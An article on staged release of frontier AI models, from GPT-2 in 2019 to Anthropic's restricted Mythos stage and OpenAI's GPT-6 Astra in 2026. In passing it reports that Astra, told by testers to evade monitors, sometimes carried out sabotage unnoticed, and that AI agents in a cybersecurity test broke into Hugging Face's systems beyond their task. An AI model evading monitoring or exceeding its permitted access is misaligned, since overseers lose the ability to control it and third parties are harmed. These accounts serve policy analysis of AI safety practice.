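# Staged Release of Frontier AI Models When Rivals Advance Quickly

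## What staged release is and how rivals can overtake it

Staged release is the practice of opening a powerful AI model to users in steps, with time between the steps to learn how people use it and to prepare for harm. The term applies mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A developer might start with a weaker version or a short list of trusted customers, then widen access as evidence comes in. The process usually ends when the model reaches general availability, meaning any ordinary customer can use it, or when the developer publishes its weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter is an open-weight model.

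The idea has since reached regulators. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes phased access among the safety measures that developers must consider. Developers first give registered users access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the users' software send requests to the model. They then widen access if monitoring goes well.

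### Forms of staged release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) lists staged release as one of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. She describes it as releasing a model over a predetermined period, with time between stages to research harms and monitor malicious users. Staged releases can differ widely in what they expand at each stage.

A developer can publish a small model first and larger, more capable ones later. It can also keep the model the same and limit who may use it, a stage known as restricted access, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It can limit functions, for instance by offering only queries at first and adding fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) later. Or it can host the model on its own servers before letting anyone download the weights. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator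 Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

Staged release differs from a plain delay because it gives outsiders something to use early, so that real use at a limited scale can inform the next decision. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists "timed release" as a separate option, in which the developer sets a date and uses the interval to reduce harm, much as security researchers hold back news of a software flaw until the vendor has fixed it. That works when people already know what needs fixing. Testing before release also differs from staged release, because only the developer and the testers it invites learn from it.

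Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe "evented release", in which a developer waits for an outside event, such as another group replicating the same technology. They write that stages can follow either a fixed timeline or such events. Their paper appeared in July 2019, midway through OpenAI's release of GPT-2, which gave staged release its name.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text, which was new. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment. It acknowledged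 that some researchers could reproduce the work, and expected withholding the model only to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

In its February post, OpenAI promised little more than a public review of the strategy after six months. It set out the staged release method in a May update. The full sequence was as follows.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
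|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First report on social impacts and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

The small February model let researchers experiment and let OpenAI observe early uses. In May OpenAI released the 355-million version, which it judged much less risky than the full model and already within many other groups' reach. The sample outputs let outsiders work on detection and bias without the larger models. In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model "in a few months", but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change that.

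From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods can detect the model's text after fine-tuning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, summarises the contract for this access. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate.

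The Cornell work was most relevant to the last step. In a survey of 200 people per model size, respondents rated the credibility of generated news stories at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. Middlebury researchers, however, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got propaganda broadly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector was much less accurate on this text. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

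Solaiman and her colleagues sorted possible offenders into three tiers: low-skilled individuals, people able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored ones. They monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign that the people talking had the skill or the plans to act. This is decent evidence about the lower two tiers but weak evidence about the third, whose activity OpenAI could not observe. Solaiman and her colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

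### Overtaken before the last step

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size of 1.5 billion parameters. Some groups deliberately held back through staged approaches of their own, including Hugging Face and, working together, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

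Later that month, a team at Brown University published the weights of a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had built it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that OpenAI's delay relied on replication being difficult, that replication was not difficult, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. The team also built a substitute for OpenAI's unpublished training data. In 2023 this substitute still had nearly 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

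Larger models followed. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) described in *CTRL* as the largest publicly released language model to date. Before release, the team had experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, review the model and ran an exercise to anticipate malicious uses. It also set up a channel for monitoring use afterwards, but it doubted that voluntary moratoriums work for a technology with so many uses. In October, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced Google's T5, with pre-trained models of up to 11 billion parameters.

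Parameter counts can exaggerate how far rivals had caught up. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used, but it was far weaker than GPT-2. In an *Addendum* to his account, he reported that it scored 43.79 on a standard word-prediction test, where lower is better, against GPT-2's 18.67. He decided not to publish the model after talking with other researchers. The Brown model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the datasets its makers tried, so it is the fairest marker of when GPT-2's capability, rather than just a model of its size, became public.

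OpenAI finished the plan anyway. In its November announcement, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August and said it had continued in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

Finishing the staged release could no longer keep the capability from anyone with modest skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate the results whether or not OpenAI published. In the final months, the Cornell team did complete its comparison of model sizes, and OpenAI had a chance to test its stronger detector. The November release also helped defenders, because detectors trained on a large model's output also recognise the output of smaller ones, while the reverse works poorly. But an earlier release of the full model would have brought that benefit sooner. The partners had held the largest version since May, so their studies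 did not depend on keeping it from the public through the autumn. The better case for finishing is that OpenAI left behind a template contract, a documented sequence of decisions, and some proof that a developer would do what it had announced.

The parties also knew little about one another. OpenAI was unsure before the announcement whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems, and it was largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed. Solaiman and her colleagues concluded that the effect of one laboratory's publication decision often depends on what the others decide.

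### Hosted models and reversible stages

Every step of the GPT-2 release was permanent. Once OpenAI had published a given size, it could not withdraw it, however people used it.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and let approved customers use the model through an API, at first in a private beta. OpenAI (2020) explained that this would bring in revenue, spare smaller organisations the expense of running such a large model, and make misuse easier to deal with. The company reviewed each application before it went live and could cut off a harmful one. It planned to "broaden access over time" and contrasted this with an open release whose terms nobody can adjust later.

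*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the difference between publishing a model's weights and hosting the model by treating the model as both information and a tool. A developer who publishes the weights gives away the information. Recipients can copy it, share it, and retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and checks that limit harmful use. A developer who hosts the model keeps the information and gives users limited access to the tool. Publishing only part of a model does not solve the problem. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not run it as released, but those who found substitute code online had full use of it.

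OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which was possible only because it hosted the models. Hosting also let OpenAI see that misuse often took other forms than those it had feared most. When the company published weights again, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Developers must rely mostly on testing before such a release, so OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the larger model for dangerous uses themselves before publishing it.

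Reversibility has limits, though. Closing an account does not undo what its owner has already done, and if a hosted model's weights leak, the developer can no longer control who uses it. More importantly, a developer can restrict access only to its own model. If a rival publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, a user who loses access to the first can switch to the second.

### The general problem

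A release plan of fixed length assumes that the capability will stay scarce for that long. Suppose the plan runs for *T* months, and a rival makes a comparable model freely available after *L* months, which is the developer's lead over that rival. The capability then stays scarce for min(*T*, *L*), whichever is shorter. If defenders first get access after *d* months, their preparation time, the part of the lead in which they can act, is

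min(*T*, *L*) − *d*.

For GPT-2, counting from the February announcement, *T* was about nine months, *L* (the lead over the Brown team) was about six, and *d* was about three for the partners who received the full model in May. Those partners had roughly three months to prepare before a comparable model was available, and the staged release continued for about three months after that. The estimate is rough, since a stricter standard for "comparable" would lengthen the lead. Once *T* exceeds *L*, a longer schedule adds no preparation time, but earlier access for defenders or a longer lead would.

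Developers must choose *T* without knowing *L*, and *L* may be short. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Training costs also fall. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20. He was commenting on an essay by Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the 2019 decision. Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

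People who accept this problem disagree about the remedy. Some would still widen access in steps, arguing that even a short lead gives defenders a head start. Others favour iterative deployment, in which developers release small improvements often and learn from how people use them. A third group wants developers to set release timing jointly, or governments to set it for them. Much of the dispute is about how long a lead lasts, whether anyone uses the time gained, and how much developers lose by waiting.

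## The case for widening access in steps

Supporters of widening access in steps accept that rivals will catch up, but argue that a developer can still use its lead well by giving a powerful model first to the people who can prepare for its spread. In 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic did this with models that could break into well-protected software with little human help. Their main published reasons were that some capabilities help attackers immediately, defenders need time, safeguards improve through limited use, and a developer can widen access later but can hardly take it back.

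### The argument

The companies' own tests support the claim about attackers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's developers do not yet know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's security team comparing Mythos Preview with the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits.

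Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". If she is right, restricting the newest model will not affect a good deal of cybercrime. The restriction still matters for attacks that older models cannot carry out, and the Firefox result suggests there are many.

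Defenders are slower because they depend on other people. Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, tell the software's maintainers, write and test a fix, and persuade users to install it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) called this work the new bottleneck in cybersecurity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Publishing a fix still leaves some danger because it shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows.

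Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. A company under competitive pressure is unlikely to hold a model back for years, so a restricted stage can at best give defenders a head start on the most important software.

The claim about safeguards is weaker than it seems. Cybersecurity filters are hard to design because a company testing its own systems and a criminal testing someone else's may send the same request. Developers can learn from limited use how often a filter blocks honest people, but not much about how often it lets attackers through, because few vetted users will try to misuse the model. To find missed attacks, developers rely on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the safeguards.

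Finally, a developer that starts too narrowly can widen access within days, but closing accounts cannot undo misuse after too wide a release. Delay can also do permanent harm if an attacker finds a flaw that an excluded defender would have fixed. OpenAI admitted that its own restrictions carry this risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Because a narrow start is easier to correct, it is the better choice, as long as the developer widens access quickly once safeguards allow it.

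In the formula given earlier, restricted access reduces *d*, the delay before defenders get the model, to almost nothing. Defenders can then use whatever lead the developer has, though none of this lengthens it.

### Anthropic's restricted stage

Anthropic let staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review beforehand, the company's first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. In late March the company accidentally leaked a draft blog post that revealed the model. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

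On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave it only to organisations responsible for important software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, such as scanning code for flaws and testing systems with simulated attacks. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

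Anthropic paid for much of this. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose maintainers often have little money. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

Anthropic also had to publicise its findings without helping attackers. It described some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that nobody can turn back into the original text. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the text, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

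Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It eventually wanted to offer other models of the same class to everyone, but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to launch new safeguards with an upcoming model in its less capable Opus line and refine them there, where a failure would do less harm than on Mythos. Security professionals whose work the safeguards interrupted would be able to apply for an exemption through a Cyber Verification Program.

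The plan set a 90-day deadline for a public report but none for wider release. According to the system card, the restriction did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold for predicting when the restriction would end.

Willison, an independent software developer, thought the caution was probably justified, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He cited people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's publicity, including Stenberg and the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who said that AI-generated security reports had recently changed from obvious rubbish into real findings. Willison also found the public fix for one of the flaws Anthropic described, in the operating system OpenBSD, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

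Anthropic widened access twice in June. When it released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, it said it planned to offer Mythos-class models to all customers soon (9to5Mac, 2026). On 2 June it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to around 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

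In the same announcement, the company acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. It wrote that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. One week later, on 9 June, it released a Mythos-class model to the public, 63 days after the restricted stage began.

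### One model at two levels of safeguards

The public model was Claude Fable 5. On the same day, Anthropic gave the existing Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Classifiers (programs trained to recognise certain kinds of content) check each customer request to Fable 5 for risky material related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. They also check for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Fable 5 answers the request unless the classifiers flag it. Flagged requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which according to Axios lacks the reasoning ability to complete such tasks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the user then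 sees a message that the weaker model is responding. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data from these models for 30 days to improve its handling of malicious use.

When a developer passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, a researcher with a harmless question still gets an answer. False alarms therefore harm users less, and the developer can make the filter more sensitive. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected false alarms to become rarer. ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic chose the cautious settings so that it could release the model sooner.

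Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. It released Fable 5 with filters that it considered strong, and accepted that they would catch some legitimate work. This probably explains how it could describe the safeguards as unfinished on 2 June and release the model on 9 June.

Most customers seem to have lost little. Puresource News reported that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any handover to Opus 4.8. That figure is an average over all users, however, so it is a poor guide to the experience of biologists or security staff, whose ordinary work resembles what the filters are designed to detect. Fable 5 ranked first on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability even with the handover switched on, four points ahead of Opus 4.8.

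The arrangement also has a weakness that the April restriction did not, because general release moved most of the protection from vetting people to filtering requests. Under Project Glasswing, an attacker had to obtain a partner's access to reach the model. Since June, every Fable 5 customer has been using the full model behind a filter, and anyone who gets a disguised request past the classifiers may get its full ability.

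Anthropic continued to vet users of Mythos 5, offering it with some safeguards removed to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Penn said the company was working on a standard scheme for other vetted users but had no clear timeline. This division between public and vetted users lasted through the summer, except from 12 June to 1 July, when US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported. On 6 October, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Security teams can apply for a tier according to the work they do, and Glasswing members moved to one called Specialized Access.

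### OpenAI's tiers for defenders

OpenAI, by contrast, had argued that cybersecurity touches almost every field, so developers cannot rely on "vetted access alone" and need several kinds of protection at once. TechInformed reported that the company planned a tiered access programme that would give vetted customers working on cyber defence stronger capabilities than ordinary users. In April 2026, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI published an action plan whose first aim was "Democratizing cyber defense".

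Through its Daybreak programme for defenders, OpenAI invites local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers to register for help with finding and fixing flaws. Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak that OpenAI built with the security firm Trail of Bits, addresses the shortage of people to check and repair the flaws the models find. Experts validate each finding before it reaches a maintainer and help to develop and test the patch, but the maintainer decides what goes into the software. Through a level of access called Daybreak Blue, vetted defenders can use OpenAI's models for more advanced cybersecurity work than the public versions allow.

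Anthropic and OpenAI both ended up with a filtered version for the public and a less filtered one for defenders. Anthropic started with defenders and then added the public. OpenAI already had both groups as customers when it trained a model that exceeded its previous safety limits.

### Astra's slowdown and release

That model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Until Astra, no OpenAI model had gone beyond High.

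OpenAI first paused work because of an accident that did not involve Astra. AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, ExploitGym, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it isolated its training systems better and extended its monitoring. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the incident showed how a typical attacker's abilities would develop over the following months.

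OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

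OpenAI paused certain large reinforcement learning runs for longer. These runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the main one on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on this test, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

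In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release but gave no date. It released the model in several steps over the following days, and has confirmed most of the dates.

On 3 September OpenAI gave access to GPT-6 Astra to what it called a limited set of organisations, which belonged to a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In that day's entry in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI described Astra as "not yet generally available" and promised wider access "over the coming days".

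The next day, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that the rollout had reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers, as Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reported. Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Codex and in Work, a part of ChatGPT for longer tasks. Using it in the ordinary chat window required a more expensive plan. The rollout was gradual, so the first Plus subscribers got Astra on 4 September and others waited longer. OpenAI's release notes up to 10 September have no separate entry for general availability, but the company's *GPT-6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*, published the week after launch, describes the model as available in Work, Codex and the API.

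OpenAI also compensated paying users for the wait. According to Notebookcheck, Sottiaux announced on the evening of 3 September that they would receive one "banked reset" for each day without Astra, counting from that date. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* explains that a banked reset lets a subscriber restore a used-up allowance to full once, whenever they choose. It has no cash value, and subscribers cannot convert it into credits. The help page does not mention Astra, so Notebookcheck's report is the only source here for the rate of one per day.

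OpenAI rolled out Astra gradually partly for safety, but a spokesperson also cited limited computing capacity, because Astra is a very large model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the rollout "messy". The days of waiting in early September are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI stages a release for safety.

The restriction on advanced cybersecurity work is better evidence. Astra's public version would help with secure code review and patching but would not write exploits that prove a flaw is real. At first, a small group of testers could use Astra for such work. OpenAI planned to relax the safeguards for more defenders through Daybreak "in the coming weeks", so that they could confirm flaws and analyse malicious software.

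### The two releases compared

The table sets out the main stages after each company publicly disclosed its model.

| Stage | Who could use the model | Length | What ended the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 200, for cybersecurity only | 63 days | Safeguards that Anthropic considered strong enough for Fable 5 |
| Anthropic, from 9 June | The public with filters (Fable 5); selected defenders with fewer safeguards (Mythos 5) | 119 days, with one interruption | Three tiers open to applications from security teams |
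| OpenAI, from 7 August | OpenAI's staff and outside testers | 27 days | OpenAI's judgement that safeguards met its framework |
| OpenAI, from 3 September | Selected organisations | One day for the first Plus subscribers, longer for others | A gradual rollout, partly limited by computing capacity |
| OpenAI, from 3 September, advanced cyber work | A small group of testers | No fixed length | A planned expansion through Daybreak |

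The biggest difference is in what defenders gained before the public release. Anthropic's first partners had at least 63 days with the model, and many had several weeks more. OpenAI spent its 27 days mainly on its own security and safeguards, and its selected customers got Astra as little as a day before ordinary subscribers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the model to businesses at first so they could address vulnerabilities, but hardly anyone could find, check and fix a serious flaw in a day. Any real advantage for OpenAI's defenders had to come after the release, from access to abilities that OpenAI blocked in the public version.

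OpenAI, however, had a firmer rule behind its delay. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development and before release, and the company published its definition of Critical before training Astra. Anthropic's choice was discretionary. It had once committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, but dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios.

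Both companies also had their own staff use the models before release. OpenAI's staff used Astra for weeks before launch, after tests that could have blocked its use and an initial period of restricted access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this experience shaped the public safeguards, including a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model, based on the one OpenAI uses internally. This is the clearest case in either release of a safeguard that improved through limited use, though the users were employees rather than customers.

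### Whether the stages were too short

Critics can fairly object that these stages were too short to matter. In April Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for its model, and Axios noted that a public version followed less than three months later. Sixty-three days is little time for work that might take years. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and opened it to customers two days later.

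The developers reply that they were waiting for safeguards and had never promised a particular length of time. Their statements before the releases support this. Anthropic named safeguards as the condition on 7 April and again on 2 June. On 7 August OpenAI gave no release date and said only that safeguards and security had to match the model's capabilities. Its delay of the large training run also ended when it met the new requirements, although it still held back some smaller experiments.

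This reply has some merit. If the filters work, releasing Fable 5 or Astra does not give attackers the dangerous abilities, and vetted defenders can keep preparing with the less filtered versions. Their preparation time then ends when a rival releases a similar model without safeguards or when attackers learn to defeat the filters, so it matters much less when ordinary customers get access.

But the reply depends entirely on the safeguards, and the companies themselves judged whether these were good enough. Neither company had announced in advance what test result its safeguards would have to reach. In results OpenAI published afterwards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI adds separate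 classifiers designed to catch such cases.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI released it anyway, because other tests showed that Astra was less likely to break safety rules. In a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in about half of cases and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in all settings.

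Releasing a model early behind cautious filters also inconveniences honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that they could interrupt tasks unrelated to security. A defender outside the vetted groups may then have to work with a restricted model while an attacker uses a less restricted one from another developer.

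Safeguards on one company's model have no effect on that other developer. Anthropic's estimate of 2 June implies that many companies would have Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027. A defender who joined Glasswing that week would have at least six months to prepare if the estimate was right, but less if a single rival moved faster than the rest.

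## The case for releasing sooner and more often

If many companies will have Mythos-class models within a year, a developer could conclude for either of two reasons that it should release its own model sooner. Supporters of iterative deployment, or frequent small releases, think early release makes AI safer. Others argue that withholding a model achieves little once rivals can match it, and meanwhile keeps a useful tool from most defenders. These arguments are independent, because iterative deployment could make sense for a developer with no rivals, and withholding could be futile even if developers learned nothing from their users.

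### Iterative deployment

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it preferred a gradual rather than sudden transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. It reasoned that people and institutions could then see what was happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low".

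OpenAI explained the policy most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), basing it on a view of how AI progresses. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. A developer who expects a leap can only practice for it, by treating today's weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

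Smaller, more frequent releases let society get used to one set of abilities before the next arrives. A developer that released nothing for two years would then present the public with two years of progress at once. Real use also reveals failures that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a new model had exposed problems its tests had not caught, and that it paused access until it had strengthened the safeguards. This is good evidence that developers learn from use, but the users were OpenAI's own staff, so it supports a small, monitored first stage more than a quick public release.

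OpenAI's 2025 statement also described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution", which started an argument about what iterative deployment means. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of its GPT-2 report, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative in spirit. The record supports him, since OpenAI reported what it had learned along the way. If GPT-2 counts as iterative deployment, the strategy can include holding a full model back for most of a year. Altman (2026) partly conceded this in *Our principles*, calling the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but crediting it with leading OpenAI to the strategy.

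### Whether frequent steps are gentler

Small steps help people adjust only if there is time between them. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship releases from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

| Period | Flagship releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 38 days |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days |
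| First half of 2026 | 23 | 8 days |

Segreto warns that the gap shrank largely because more companies started releasing models, and that each company still takes a month or two between releases. But new entrants cannot explain the latest change, because all seven developers were already releasing models in 2025. They released almost as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Although a customer can follow just one company's products, a hospital's security team has to prepare for every company's models because an attacker can use any of them.

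A simple calculation shows what frequent release can and cannot do. Suppose the capability of the best public model grows by *r* units a year, and new models come out every *g* years. Each step then has size *r* × *g*, so releasing twice as often halves the steps. Now suppose an institution needs *a* years to adapt to a new model. On average it will be

*r* × *a*

units behind the public frontier, however often the releases come. If capability grows by 12 units a year and adaptation takes six months, the institution is 6 units behind whether models arrive monthly or quarterly. Frequent release makes each surprise smaller and lets people start adapting earlier. It does not make them adapt any faster.

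Even frequent releases can bring large jumps in capability. Mythos Preview and Astra were both far better at writing exploits than the models before them. A smooth rise in general ability can still take a model past the point where a particular kind of attack begins to work. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that precautions which worked on one model can fail on the next, and that if capabilities grow exponentially, a developer that waits to see harm before responding will respond too late. OpenAI had partly anticipated these objections in its 2025 statement, where it advised acting before risks fully materialise and called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

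OpenAI has also become less sure that society will keep up. *AI progress and recommendations*, which it published in November 2025, describes two schools of thought, one of which holds that people will have a chance to adapt to AI as they did to the printing press and the internet. According to Fortune, Altman told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon a month later that he worried about "the rate of change" and whether people would have time to adapt.

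Frequent releases may also speed up rivals, since each launch shows them what is possible and gives them a reason to shorten their own testing. This would raise *r* in the calculation above. If growth rose from 12 to 15 units a year, the institution would be 7.5 units behind instead of 6. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that deployment might accelerate "an unsafe race", and said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

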